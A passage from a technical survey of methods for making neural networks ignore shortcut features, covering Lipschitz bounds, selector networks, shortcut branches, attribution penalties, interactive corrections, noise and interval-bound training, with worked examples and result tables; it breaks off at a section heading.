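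The limit must also suit the task. Let the two-input model be w₁x₁ + v(0.1x₂), with both |w₁| and |v| at most L. Fitting the training data perfectly requires w₁ + 0.1v = 2.

| L | Largest shortcut weight in a model that fits | Lowest output in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model fits (the output is at most 1.1x₁) | – |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.6x₁ |
| 20 | 2 | −2x₁ |

At L = 20, a model can rely entirely on the shortcut, as if there were no scaling. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) shows the same interaction on a small classification problem. A network with L = 1 fitted the data poorly, and either raising L to 10 or rescaling the data gave a much better fit. Scaling the output also matters, because dividing a classifier's scores by a number τ divides L by τ, as *LiST* (2026) points out. A bound on the score is therefore informative only relative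 to the typical differences between scores.

### Enforcing the bound

Calculating a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all networks. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, instead compute an upper bound and constrain it during training. For layers applied in sequence, multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, so two layers with constants of 3 each form a network whose constant is at most 9.

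Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, build a network with m layers in which the output's derivative with respect to each input has size at most L. Before each use of a weight matrix, their method adds up the absolute weights in each column and scales down any column whose sum exceeds L^(1/m) to that value. The product of the layers' largest column sums is then at most L. They replace the usual activation max(0, z) with one that sorts values within small groups, because with max(0, z) such a network could not fit even |x| when L = 1. Because they measure a change in the inputs by the sum of the absolute changes, each input's derivative has its own limit, and rescaling one input changes only that input's limit.

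Their method can also restrict the direction of an effect. If every derivative of g lies between −L and L, the function

f(x) = g(x) + Lxᵢ

has a derivative between 0 and 2L with respect to xᵢ. A pneumonia model of this form could not treat asthma itself as a sign of low risk, although it could still do so through wheezing or another proxy. Kitouni and colleagues warn against requiring the output to rise with each of two inputs that are exact opposites in the data.

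Small networks can satisfy such limits with little loss of accuracy. Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, trained networks with about 500 weights to recognise muons and electrons in a particle detector. They compared these with otherwise identical networks whose limits were too large to matter. On undistorted simulated data, both kinds performed identically. When the simulation displaced two muon stations by 20 mm in opposite directions, the limited network found 83% of muons and the other found 75%. With electron showers 30% wider, the figures were 81% and 76%. Small distortions hardly affected either network, and the muon displacement was far larger than anyone expects in operation. The limit applied to all inputs, so the experiment doesn't test suppressing one chosen feature.

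Large language models are much harder to bound usefully. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 145 million weights. With its Lipschitz constant bounded at 10, the model predicted 21.2% of the next tokens (words or word fragments) correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model took a bound of 10²⁶⁴. To keep the product Led below 1 for a change of 1, e would then have to be below 10⁻²⁶⁴, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so scaling the feature would delete it.

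Such a bound is probably very loose. On one batch of text, the largest activation was 160 in the bounded model and 148,480 in the ordinary one, so the bounded model was operating far from its worst case. One alternative is interval bounds, which training can tighten around the marked inputs. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales bounded image models to billions of weights and reports improvements of 3% and 8% over earlier bounded models on ImageNet, for two sizes of image change.

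Scaling also requires knowing where the feature is whenever the network makes a prediction. The location of a column in a table is already known, but for a bandage in a photograph, a person or a program has to draw a mask for every new image, whereas a gradient penalty needs masks only during training.

### Selector networks

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, use two networks. A selector reads the whole text and chooses some of its words, and a predictor sees only those words. The aim was to show people which words a prediction rests on, but the design also withholds the rest of the text from the predictor. Nobody has to mark the right words. With zₜ = 1 for each selected word, the cost of one example is

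‖prediction from selected words − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

The second term favours selecting few words, and the third favours unbroken phrases. Each word is either selected or left out, so the selector has no ordinary gradient. Training instead samples selections and makes those with a low loss more likely.

Lei and colleagues trained the networks on beer reviews whose writers had rated look, smell and palate separately. These ratings are strongly correlated (63.5% on average), so a network can use remarks about the smell as a shortcut for predicting the look rating. The table shows how many of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had marked as being about the right aspect, in a set of 994 reviews. The attention model is a single network that weights words by importance.

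| Aspect | Share of words selected by the selector | Attention model, precision | Selector, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 14% | 80.6% | 96.3% |
| Smell | 7% | 88.4% | 95.1% |
| Palate | 7% | 65.3% | 80.2% |

Unselected words can still affect the prediction because the selector takes them as input. In the extreme case, the selector predicts the rating itself and encodes it in its choice of words. For example, if every review contains both "the" and "a", the selector could choose "the" for good beers and "a" for bad ones, and the predictor would learn this code. Its predictions would be accurate, although neither word explains them.

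The training objective even favours such a code. Selecting the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" in the middle of a review adds a penalty of 6λ₁ + 2λ₂, while selecting a single coded word adds λ₁ + 2λ₂. If both allow a perfect prediction, the penalty for the code is lower by 5λ₁. Limiting the selection to a few words does not prevent this, because the choice of one word out of 100 can distinguish up to 100 labels.

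The selector can leak a target feature in the same way. If a rule forbids selecting the hospital tag on an X-ray, the selector can still read the tag and choose the left lung for one hospital and the right lung for another. The output then depends on the tag even though the predictor never sees it. Hiding the tag from the selector too would prevent this, but that amounts to blanking the tag out of the input.

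The precision figures are evidence against a code made of arbitrary words, at least for look and smell, but the selector could still encode information through which words it picks within the right sentence. A more direct check is to train another predictor on randomly selected words, which cannot carry a code, and apply it to the selector's choices. If the new predictor does much worse than the original, the original may have relied on a code, although the new one could also do worse because the selector's choices differ from the random selections it was trained on.

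### A separate branch for the shortcut

A network can also learn the shortcut in a part that people later remove. Clark and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a model that sees only the shortcut and outputs class probabilities b. They then train the main network, with probabilities p, through the combined prediction

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b).

This product of experts multiplies the two probabilities for each class and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. After training, the main network predicts alone.

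Suppose there are two classes and the shortcut indicates the right one in 90 of 100 examples, so b is 0.9 for the class it indicates. At the start, p is ½ for both classes, so p̂ equals b. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p̂, which is 0.1 in each of the 90 examples where the shortcut is right and 0.9 in each of the other 10. The gradients that favour following the shortcut total 90 × 0.1 = 9, and those against it total 10 × 0.9 = 9, so they cancel. In ordinary training, the gradient for every example starts at 0.5, so the totals are 45 and 5.

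The cancellation also works for proxies. If another input predicts the label only through its relation to the shortcut, using it does not help the main network, because b already contains that information. Averaging can have a similar advantage, as in the loan example, because the model has the target feature during training. Scaling lacks this advantage because it leaves a proxy easier to use than the feature itself. With cancellation, however, the main network still receives the whole input, so its dependence on the shortcut is not guaranteed to be small.

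Clark and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. The probability of a class given the whole input is then proportional to

P(class | rest) × P(class | shortcut) / P(class),

so training the product encourages the main network to learn the first factor. The assumption fails if, for example, doctors bandage the larger lesions within each diagnosis.

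A perfect shortcut is a more serious problem. If b is almost 1 for the correct class in every example, the gradients are almost zero, and the main network learns hardly anything, even from the core feature. The method therefore needs some examples in which the shortcut is wrong.

*RUBi* (Cadene and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to answering questions about images, where a network can often guess the answer from the question alone. A branch that sees only the question produces a mask that multiplies the main network's scores. If the question alone suggests the right answer, the mask raises that answer's score, which lowers the loss and gives the example less influence. The mask raises the loss when the question suggests a wrong answer. The branch and the main network train together and share the part that reads the question, but the branch's own loss does not update that part.

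*A survey on VQA_Datasets and Approaches* (2021) reports higher average accuracy for a model trained with RUBi than for models such as UpDn and MuRel on VQA-CP v2, a dataset whose test answers follow different patterns from its training answers. The models also differ in architecture, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of RUBi's branch.

Both methods require someone to know what the shortcut is. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by training a weak model on the whole input, freezing it and using its predictions as b. This works to the extent that the weak model learns only shortcuts. If it also learns the core feature, the product discourages the main network from learning that feature, much as "find-another-explanation" fails when the first model uses both features equally.

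### What each design needs

The table compares the designs, assuming that someone has identified the target feature. The design in the last row can use a weak model instead of this knowledge.

| Design | Needed in advance | Guarantee | Effect on proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A way to set the feature to other values, and weights for them | Changing the feature never changes the output | They keep the influence they had in the trained model |
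| Scaling under a Lipschitz bound | The feature's position in every input, including in use, and a suitable L | A change of d moves the output by at most Led | They can replace the feature at full strength |
| Selector | Inputs the selector may not choose | The feature reaches the predictor only through the selection | The selector can choose them |
| Shortcut branch | A model that predicts from the shortcut, and examples where it is wrong | None | Training gives little reason to use them |

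## Penalties on other attributions and corrections from people, 2018 to 2026

The 2017 penalty acts on the input gradient, which can differ sharply between nearly identical images and vanishes where the output is flat. The penalty also sums the squared gradients of individual pixels, so it understates the effect of regions whose pixels act together. Suppose each of 1,000 masked pixels has a gradient of 0.01. The squares sum to 0.1, but brightening all the pixels by 1 changes the output by 10. A single pixel with a gradient of 0.32 has about the same penalty, but brightening it by 1 changes the output by only 0.32.

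Later methods keep the extra term in the loss but apply it to a different attribution.

### Averaging gradients between examples

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, use the name "attribution prior" for any training penalty on attributions. Their own attribution, expected gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the training data:

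φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,

where x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is zero. If the training examples are 0 and 2, equally often, Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1 with the first as baseline and 0 with the second, so the expected gradient is ½.

Integrated Gradients is too slow for most training because each score takes many gradient calculations. Erion and colleagues cite an earlier attempt in which it made training up to 30 times slower. With expected gradients, they draw a single x′ and α for each example at each step, which adds only one gradient calculation. They rely on the sampling errors to average out over many steps.

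Squaring each of these single draws makes a penalty stricter than squaring their average. In the example, a draw gives 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The average is ½, which squares to ¼, but the average of the squared draws is 1. Squaring each draw therefore also penalizes steep gradients between training examples when those gradients would cancel in the average, which helps when the aim is to remove dependence altogether.

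Erion and colleagues mainly penalise relations between scores, although the scores can also be penalised inside a mask. For images, they penalise the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels' scores, so that the network responds smoothly across the image. On CIFAR-10 with strong random noise, this more than doubled accuracy, whereas the same penalty on plain gradients did not. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. They had allowed a loss of up to 10%, and when they limited it to 1%, the gain in robustness was modest. The experiment is evidence about robustness to noise rather than reliance on shortcuts, because nobody specified a feature for the network to ignore.

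### Scores from the forward pass

Rieger and colleagues introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP) in 2020. Contextual decomposition splits every activation vector into a part β from the target feature and a part γ from everything else. A linear layer with weights W turns these into Wβ and Wγ. For an activation function σ, one common rule assigns σ(β) to the target feature and σ(β + γ) − σ(β) to the rest. For max(0, z) with β = 2 and γ = −1, the output of 1 splits into 2 and −1. Training penalises the target feature's part of the network's final output.

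Because β can start as a whole patch of pixels, this method scores the patch as a unit. The scores depend on the rule for activation functions, though, and that rule is a convention. Rieger and colleagues reported that CDEP was far more efficient than expected gradients. Erion and colleagues, who developed expected gradients, attribute this result to errors in the reimplementation of their method and report that it often trains faster than CDEP.

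*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) tested CDEP on ISIC19, a collection of skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches. Accuracy was 87.9% with CDEP and 88.4% without it. The study had no version of the collection without patches to show what accuracy to expect.

Zhang, Williams and Toni, in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, penalise the activations themselves. A convolutional layer preserves the layout of the image, so a mask shrunk to the layer's size marks the activations that lie over a hospital tag. The Targeted Activation Penalty (TAP) is

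(1/L) Σₗ ‖Mₗ ⊙ Aₗ‖₁,

where L is the number of penalised layers, Mₗ is the shrunken mask, Aₗ is the sum of the layer's activations at each position and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. Zhang and colleagues widen the mask by one pixel on each side before shrinking it, because each activation also depends on neighbouring pixels.

The forward pass already computes these activations, so TAP needs no second derivatives. The table gives training speed in steps per second.

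| Network | No penalty | TAP | 2017 gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 38.5 | 36.7 | 12.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 3.0 |

With the activation function max(0, z), the penalty pushes the marked units towards the region where both their output and their slope are zero. If the activations are small but not zero, later layers can amplify them, just as they can amplify a scaled-down input when there is no Lipschitz bound. Activations outside the mask can also carry information about the tag, because each position in a deep layer summarises a large area of the image.

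Zhang and colleagues tested TAP on chest X-rays by adding the text "ABC" to healthy cases and "XYZ" to cases of pneumonia. With TAP, all three networks performed almost as well as networks trained on clean X-rays, and swapping the tags hardly affected them. The 2017 penalty left DenseNet-121 relying on the tags. On knee X-rays with a different tag for each of five grades of arthritis, the 2017 penalty left clear reliance on the tags, while TAP left little. But Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of every penalty using validation images with reassigned tags. Reassigning artificial tags is easy, but making the same change to a shortcut already present in the data is often impossible.

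### Encouraging a feature

Doctors look for established signs of melanoma, and a network may use only some of them. Blunk, Penzel and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Debiasing*, therefore train with a loss that can reward the use of a feature as well as penalise it:

L + λ(Σ ‖cᵢ‖ over discouraged features − Σ ‖cᵢ‖ over encouraged features),

where L is the ordinary loss and cᵢ measures the influence of feature i. They call this feature steering.

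The reward can grow without limit. In the two-input example, rewarding x₁ with λw₁² gives the loss

m(2 − w₁ − w₂)² − λw₁².

The weights (1000, −998) fit the training data perfectly and receive a reward of 1,000,000λ. Larger weights receive an even larger reward, so the loss has no minimum. In use, where x₂ = −x₁, the model with weights (1000, −998) would output 1998x₁ instead of 2x₁.

Blunk and colleagues saw predictions collapse in this way on artificial data in which nine inputs carried only as much information as six. When they encouraged the network to use three of the inputs and measured influence with contextual decomposition, the mean squared error rose from 0 to 45.5 at λ = 0.01 and to more than 9 million at λ = 1. Their other measure was conditional mutual information, which is how much a feature reveals about the prediction once the label is known. They rescaled it so that it could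 not exceed 1, and the error at λ = 1 was only 0.005.

A statistical measure of this kind also works for properties that no mask can isolate. In Colored MNIST, the network has to tell digits below 5 from the others, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label in 80% of training images and in half of the test images. Penalising a related measure of the association between colour and prediction raised test accuracy from 58% to 70%.

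However, this measures association in the data rather than the model's dependence on a feature. In the two-input example, the label determines x₂, so once the label is known, x₂ adds no information about the prediction. The score for x₂ is therefore zero for every model, and the penalty has no effect.

### Marking what should matter

Concept-guided fine-tuning, which Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, published in March 2026, marks the core features and treats the rest of the image as the target feature. It adjusts vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and combine information from them, and works in four steps:

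1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visible concepts for each class, such as a long beak for a bird.
2. A segmentation model, GroundedSAM, finds these concepts in each training image. Together they form the mask.
3. The method computes a relevance map Φ by passing the output score back through the layers and dividing it among the patches.
4. Training raises Φ inside the mask and lowers it outside, while a third term keeps the network's predictions close to its original ones.

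The fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. Elisha and colleagues compared concept masks with outlines of the whole object for the network ViT-B. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard ImageNet networks misclassify.

| Mask | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 81.5% | 16.1% |
| Whole object | 80.3% | 24.1% |
| Concepts | 82.6% | 26.1% |

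Most of the gain on ImageNet-A therefore did not require concepts. The further gain of two percentage points is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives 24.1% and 27.8% for the same method on the same photographs.

Penalising relevance outside the mask mattered more for ImageNet-A than rewarding relevance inside it. Accuracy stayed at 24.1% without the reward but fell to 19.1% without the penalty. On drawings and other artistic images, removing the reward did more harm than removing the penalty. The gains on ImageNet-A were at least as large for classes left out of the fine-tuning, so the network had learned more than where to look for particular objects.

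### Constraining the average response

Sometimes a person knows how the output should vary with an input. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, published in July 2026, build this knowledge into training. The partial dependence of f on xₛ is the average output when xₛ has the value v and the other inputs come from the N training examples:

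PD(v) = (1/N) Σₙ f(example n with xₛ = v).

The penalty is the average of (PD(v) − g(v))² over a set of values v, where g is the expected curve. A person can specify the general form of g, such as a logarithm, and let training find the constants.

For a target feature, g would be a constant, although Claes and colleagues concentrate on features that should matter. In the two-input example, the partial dependence on x₂ is w₂v plus a constant, so matching a constant g would require w₂ = 0. This works even though x₁ and x₂ always agree in training, because the average combines each value of x₂ with the x₁ of other examples.

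A model can depend on a feature even if its average partial dependence curve is flat. For example, if f = x₁xₛ and x₁ averages 0, the partial dependence on xₛ is zero everywhere, but xₛ affects almost every prediction. Claes and colleagues acknowledge that opposite effects can cancel and suggest constraining the curve for each example separately.

The choice of values v had a large effect. In one test, networks predicted the strength of concrete from its age and seven other properties, with a logarithmic curve for age. The training samples were at most 15 days old, and the test samples were older. When the penalty covered evenly spaced ages across the whole range, the errors were close to those of networks trained on samples of all ages. When it covered only the ages in the training data, it reduced the errors somewhat if there were enough training samples. With fewer samples, the errors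 were no lower than with ordinary training, and could be higher. A penalty on a shortcut may also need to cover values that are missing from the training data.

The main drawback is that each value v requires a prediction for every training example. Using a random subset of the examples reduces the computation but makes the estimate noisier.

### Corrections in a loop

In the methods so far, someone supplies the masks or the expected curve before training. Explanatory interactive learning collects corrections as training proceeds. Friedrich and colleagues describe it as a loop:

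1. Train the model on the examples that already have labels and corrections.
2. Select new examples, at random or by a rule such as the model's uncertainty.
3. Show a person the prediction and an attribution map for each.
4. The person corrects the label if necessary and marks the inputs that should not have mattered.
5. Add the corrections to the training data and retrain. Repeat until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

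Showing the attribution lets the person correct a prediction that is right for a wrong reason, which a label alone cannot do.

The marks can serve as masks for a penalty. CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting introduced in 2019, instead uses them to create altered examples. It makes several copies of the marked example, changes the marked region in each and keeps the label. It works with any kind of model because it changes only the data. In the two-input example, copies with a random x₂ of the same variance and mean 0 have an average squared error of m(2 − w₁)² + mw₂². The second term acts like the gradient penalty λ₁w₂².

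Friedrich and colleagues compared six ways of using the marks. They used the skin-lesion photographs, Decoy MNIST, and a version of Decoy MNIST with pictures of clothing, with exact masks instead of marks made by a person. The table gives test accuracy. Grad-CAM scores regions of the image from the activations and gradients of a late convolutional layer. The influence-function method combines the input gradient with an estimate of how a change in a training input would change the model.

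| Correction | Decoy MNIST | Decoy clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on input gradients (2017) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty with influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| Reward on Grad-CAM | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Altered examples (CAIPI) | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

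Without the grey squares, accuracy was 98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing. Training with the 2017 penalty reached both figures, so on these simple datasets none of the replacements was clearly better. Rewarding relevance in the right place did not stop the network from using the square on the clothing images.

No method improved accuracy on skin lesions. Most methods lowered the attributions on the patches, but this does not prove that the network relied on them less. After training with the gradient penalty, some attribution maps highlighted dark corners of the photographs, another possible shortcut that nobody had marked.

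Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues report larger losses in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026). They trained a network to classify people in everyday photographs as male or female, and used outlines of the people to simulate a user who marks the background as irrelevant. They tested 22 variants of CAIPI, the 2017 penalty and a combination of both.

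Accuracy fell in 20 of the 22 runs with correction. It was 74.6% without correction, 75.4% in the best CAIPI run (about two more of the 257 test images correct) and 62.9% in the worst run, which used the combination. The run whose attributions overlapped most with the person reached only 66.1%. The test photographs presumably contain the same background cues as the training photographs, so a network that stops using them should lose some accuracy. The study has no test set in which those cues fail, so it did not measure whether correction helps in that case.

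Satriani and colleagues also report fairer errors, because women's share of the misclassified people fell from 53.8% to 52.0% in the 66.1% run. But the corrected network made more errors in total. By these percentages, the number of misclassified women rose from about 35 to 45, and the number of misclassified men rose from about 30 to 42.

### How many masks, and what if they are wrong

Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen masks were enough for the 2017 penalty on the decoy images, while CAIPI needed considerably more. They also tried masks that covered only part of the square and masks placed arbitrarily. The table gives the change in test accuracy on Decoy MNIST, in percentage points, compared with no correction.

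| Correction | Correct masks | Incomplete masks | Arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on input gradients (2017) | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 |
| Penalty with influence functions | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| Reward on Grad-CAM | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 |
| Altered examples (CAIPI) | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |

Incomplete masks hurt CAIPI because its altered copies still contained part of the square, which was enough to reveal the label.

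Other models can supply the masks when people's time is too expensive. Zhang and colleagues trained a teacher network on a few X-rays without tags and marked the pixels where its input gradient was small. A teacher trained on 1% of the chest X-rays, about 50 images, gave masks that worked about as well as those from a teacher trained on 10%. With randomly placed masks, two of the three networks still relied on the tags.

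On knee X-rays, the teacher's masks worked reasonably well for only one of the three networks. Marking more pixels did not help, and it made two of the networks more sensitive to the tags. The masks can also cover core features, because the teacher's gradient can be small on them.

Elisha and colleagues report two other weaknesses of concept masks. The language model sometimes proposes concepts that nobody can outline, such as a lion's aggressive behaviour, and the segmentation model often misses very small parts. They recommend that experts compile the lists of concepts for specialised fields such as medical imaging, where many of the documented shortcuts occur.

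On Decoy MNIST, CDEP improved almost as much with arbitrary masks as with correct ones, which is the most troubling of these results. Most of the improvement therefore cannot have come from the information in the masks. Most papers on these penalties would not reveal such a problem, because they test only correct masks, and that cannot show whether the network used the correction.

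## Training on altered inputs and bounding the worst case, 2019 to 2025

A network can also learn to ignore a feature by training on examples in which the feature changes but the label stays the same. The simplest change is random noise. Later methods search for the change to the masked inputs that harms the prediction most, or compute an upper bound on the harm that any such change could do.

### Noise as a gradient penalty

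Suppose training adds a random number ξ, with mean 0 and variance s², to the target feature xₛ each time it uses an example. If ξ is small, the output becomes approximately

f + ξf′ + ½ξ²f″,

where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of f with respect to xₛ. The average squared error over all values of ξ is then

(f − y)² + s²[(f′)² + (f − y)f″],

plus smaller terms. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed why the term with f″ drops out. With enough data, the output of a flexible network approaches the average label for each input. The errors f − y then average out to nearly zero, even if individual errors are large. (The formula in the paper gives this term half its correct size, which makes no difference once it drops out.) What remains is the ordinary loss plus s²(f′)², a gradient penalty of strength s².

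In the two-input example, the calculation is exact because the model is linear. Noise on x₂ gives the average loss

m(2 − w₁ − w₂)² + s²w₂²,

where m is again the average of x₁². This is the loss of the 2017 penalty with λ₁ = s², so it selects (2, 0).

Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, studied networks with a fixed, random first layer. As the number of noisy copies of the inputs grows, training on them becomes equivalent to a weighted form of weight decay. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) combines noise with an explicit gradient penalty and reports a smoother output for little extra computation.

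Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, show that noise confined to certain directions penalises only the part of the gradient along those directions. Noise added only to the features a mask selects therefore penalises only the gradient with respect to those features. They add noise along the surface on which the data lie, because ordinary noise mostly produces unlikely inputs. This improved accuracy when the surface was strongly curved.

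Such noise would not remove a shortcut. In the two-input example, the training data lie on the line x₂ = x₁, and a step along this line changes both inputs equally. The output changes in proportion to w₁ + w₂, which is 2 in every model that fits the data, so all these models receive the same penalty. The noise must move inputs off the line to produce different penalties.

### Large changes and confident classifiers

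Noise and gradient penalties differ when the changes to the input are large. For max(0, xₛ − 1) at xₛ = 0 with the label 0, the gradient penalty is zero, but noise with s = 1 adds about 0.075 to the average squared error. The gradient penalty can also be too large. The rapidly varying function 0.01 sin(1000xₛ) has a squared slope of 100 at 0, but the same noise adds only about 0.00005. In both cases, noise gives the better measure of how much the output varies.

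Bishop also derived the penalty for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. With two classes, a score z and a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), small noise adds

½s²p(1 − p)(z′)²,

where z′ is the slope of the score. The factor p(1 − p) is almost zero for confident predictions. Take the earlier classifier with z = 10xₛ at xₛ = 2, and suppose its prediction is correct. For noise with s = 1, the formula gives an addition of 0.0000001 to the loss. The actual addition is about 0.09, because about 2% of the draws push the score below zero and reverse the prediction. Noise on a shortcut therefore has to be large enough to change some predictions, or it will hardly affect a confident classifier.

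### Erased inputs and edited texts

Another common alteration erases random parts of each input. *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation* analyzes this for linear regression when each feature is replaced, with a fixed probability, by its average. Training this way is equivalent to adding a penalty on pairs of features whose contributions (weight times value) tend to cancel. Uncorrelated features incur no penalty, and for two nearly identical features the penalty is lowest when they contribute equally.

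This preference is wrong for the two-input example. Erasing each input independently half the time gives weights of (4/3, 4/3), and the network then outputs 0 in use. Erasing only x₂, however rarely, gives (2, 0). Random erasure therefore spreads the network's reliance over redundant features, so someone still has to identify which feature is the shortcut.

A similar procedure sets the erased inputs to zero and scales up the others. It acts like weight decay that is stronger on inputs with a large variance or an average far from zero. No exact formula is known for neural networks, but the paper reports tests of networks with up to ten hidden layers on three tables of customer and census data. The tests used Integrated Gradients in place of the contributions, and each penalty fell as the corresponding kind of erasing increased.

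People can alter text inputs by editing the words. Suppose the name "Spielberg" occurs mostly in positive film reviews. An editor can replace the name and keep the label, or keep the name but rewrite a positive review as a negative one and change the label. Adding either kind of edited review to the original data weakens the link between the name and the label.

The two-input example shows the effect of changing the meaning. The edit turns (x₁, x₁) with label 2x₁ into (−x₁, x₁) with label −2x₁. Averaged over originals and edits, the squared error is

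m(2 − w₁)² + mw₂²,

the same loss that CAIPI's randomised copies give. Editors who change the meaning don't have to know what the shortcut is, but they have to leave it alone. If they reverse many reviews with the same few words, those words can become a new shortcut.

### Why a gradient penalty needs a smooth network

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) argues that the 2017 penalty works across all inputs only if the whole network is smooth. Otherwise, the output can still change with the masked features at inputs between the training examples, as in the earlier Decoy MNIST case.

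They demonstrated this with a small network on two-dimensional data, where the vertical coordinate should not matter. A network that ignores it has a vertical decision boundary. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary was nearly vertical at each training point but curved in between, and adding strong weight decay straightened it.

Their formal argument uses a Gaussian process, a method that fits functions with adjustable smoothness. They state a lower bound on how much the output changes with the shortcut, which shrinks as the function becomes smoother. A positive lower bound can't hold in general, because reversing the sign of every label also reverses the sign of every change in the output.

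A simpler bound supports the same conclusion. In a network with one hidden layer of max(0, z) units, moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most ½Sr, where S is the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay reduces S and so limits the effects of both the shortcut and the core features, even far from the training examples.

### Searching for the worst change

Heo and colleagues instead train on the most harmful change to the masked inputs. Their loss is

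ℓ(f(x), y) + α max ℓ(f(x + m ⊙ ξ), y), where |ξᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here m is the mask, α weights the second term, and ε limits how far each masked input can move while the core features stay fixed.

For small ε, this is also a gradient penalty. Gong, Dou and Farnia show in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* that the worst change of this kind raises the loss by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, with an error of order ε². The 2017 penalty and random noise use the sum of the squared gradients instead.

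The difference matters when many pixels act together. In the earlier example, 1,000 masked pixels each have a gradient of 0.01, so the absolute values sum to 10, and brightening every pixel by 1 changes the output by 10. Independent noise mostly cancels across these pixels, but the worst-case change moves them all in the harmful direction.

Gong and colleagues also derive a version for maps of where experts look in an image. It allows larger changes in areas the experts look at less, so training suppresses the gradient more strongly there.

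Finding the exact maximum is too hard for most networks, so Heo and colleagues use three substitutes. One averages the loss over random noise inside the mask. Another is an attack called projected gradient descent, which repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the masked inputs.
2. Move each masked input a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If an input has moved further than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit.

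They used seven repetitions. An attack may miss the worst change, so it gives only a lower limit on the maximum. Their remaining substitute, interval bound propagation, gives an upper limit.

### Interval bounds on one layer

Interval bound propagation here limits the output, whereas the certified gradient intervals described earlier limit the slope. If the ranges entering a layer have centres c and radii r, a layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

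centre = Wc + b, radius = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

Suppose the core feature x₁ is 1 and the masked feature xₛ is 0.5. With ε = 0.5, xₛ can be anything from 0 to 1. The network has two hidden units and a score for the correct class:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2xₛ − 1), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − xₛ), z = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5.

Before the activation function, the first unit has centre 1 and radius 2 × 0.5 = 1, so its range is [0, 2]. The second has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, so its range is [0, 1]. Neither range includes negative numbers, so max(0, ·) leaves both unchanged. Adding the limits gives a score between −0.5 and 2.5.

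| Case | Score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original input, xₛ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Actual worst case, xₛ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Lower limit from the intervals | −0.5 | 0.97 |

The lower limit is below the true minimum because it assumes both h₁ = 0, which requires xₛ = 0, and h₂ = 0, which requires xₛ = 1. Training on the loss of 0.97 is still useful because reducing that loss raises the guaranteed score. If the lower limit is above zero, no value of xₛ in the range can change the decision. With more than two classes, the method combines the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limits for the others.

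Each added layer loosens the limits, so Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks of fewer than four layers. On skin-lesion images, training with intervals took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.3 times for the 2017 penalty and 4.9 times for the attack.

### The results of Heo and colleagues

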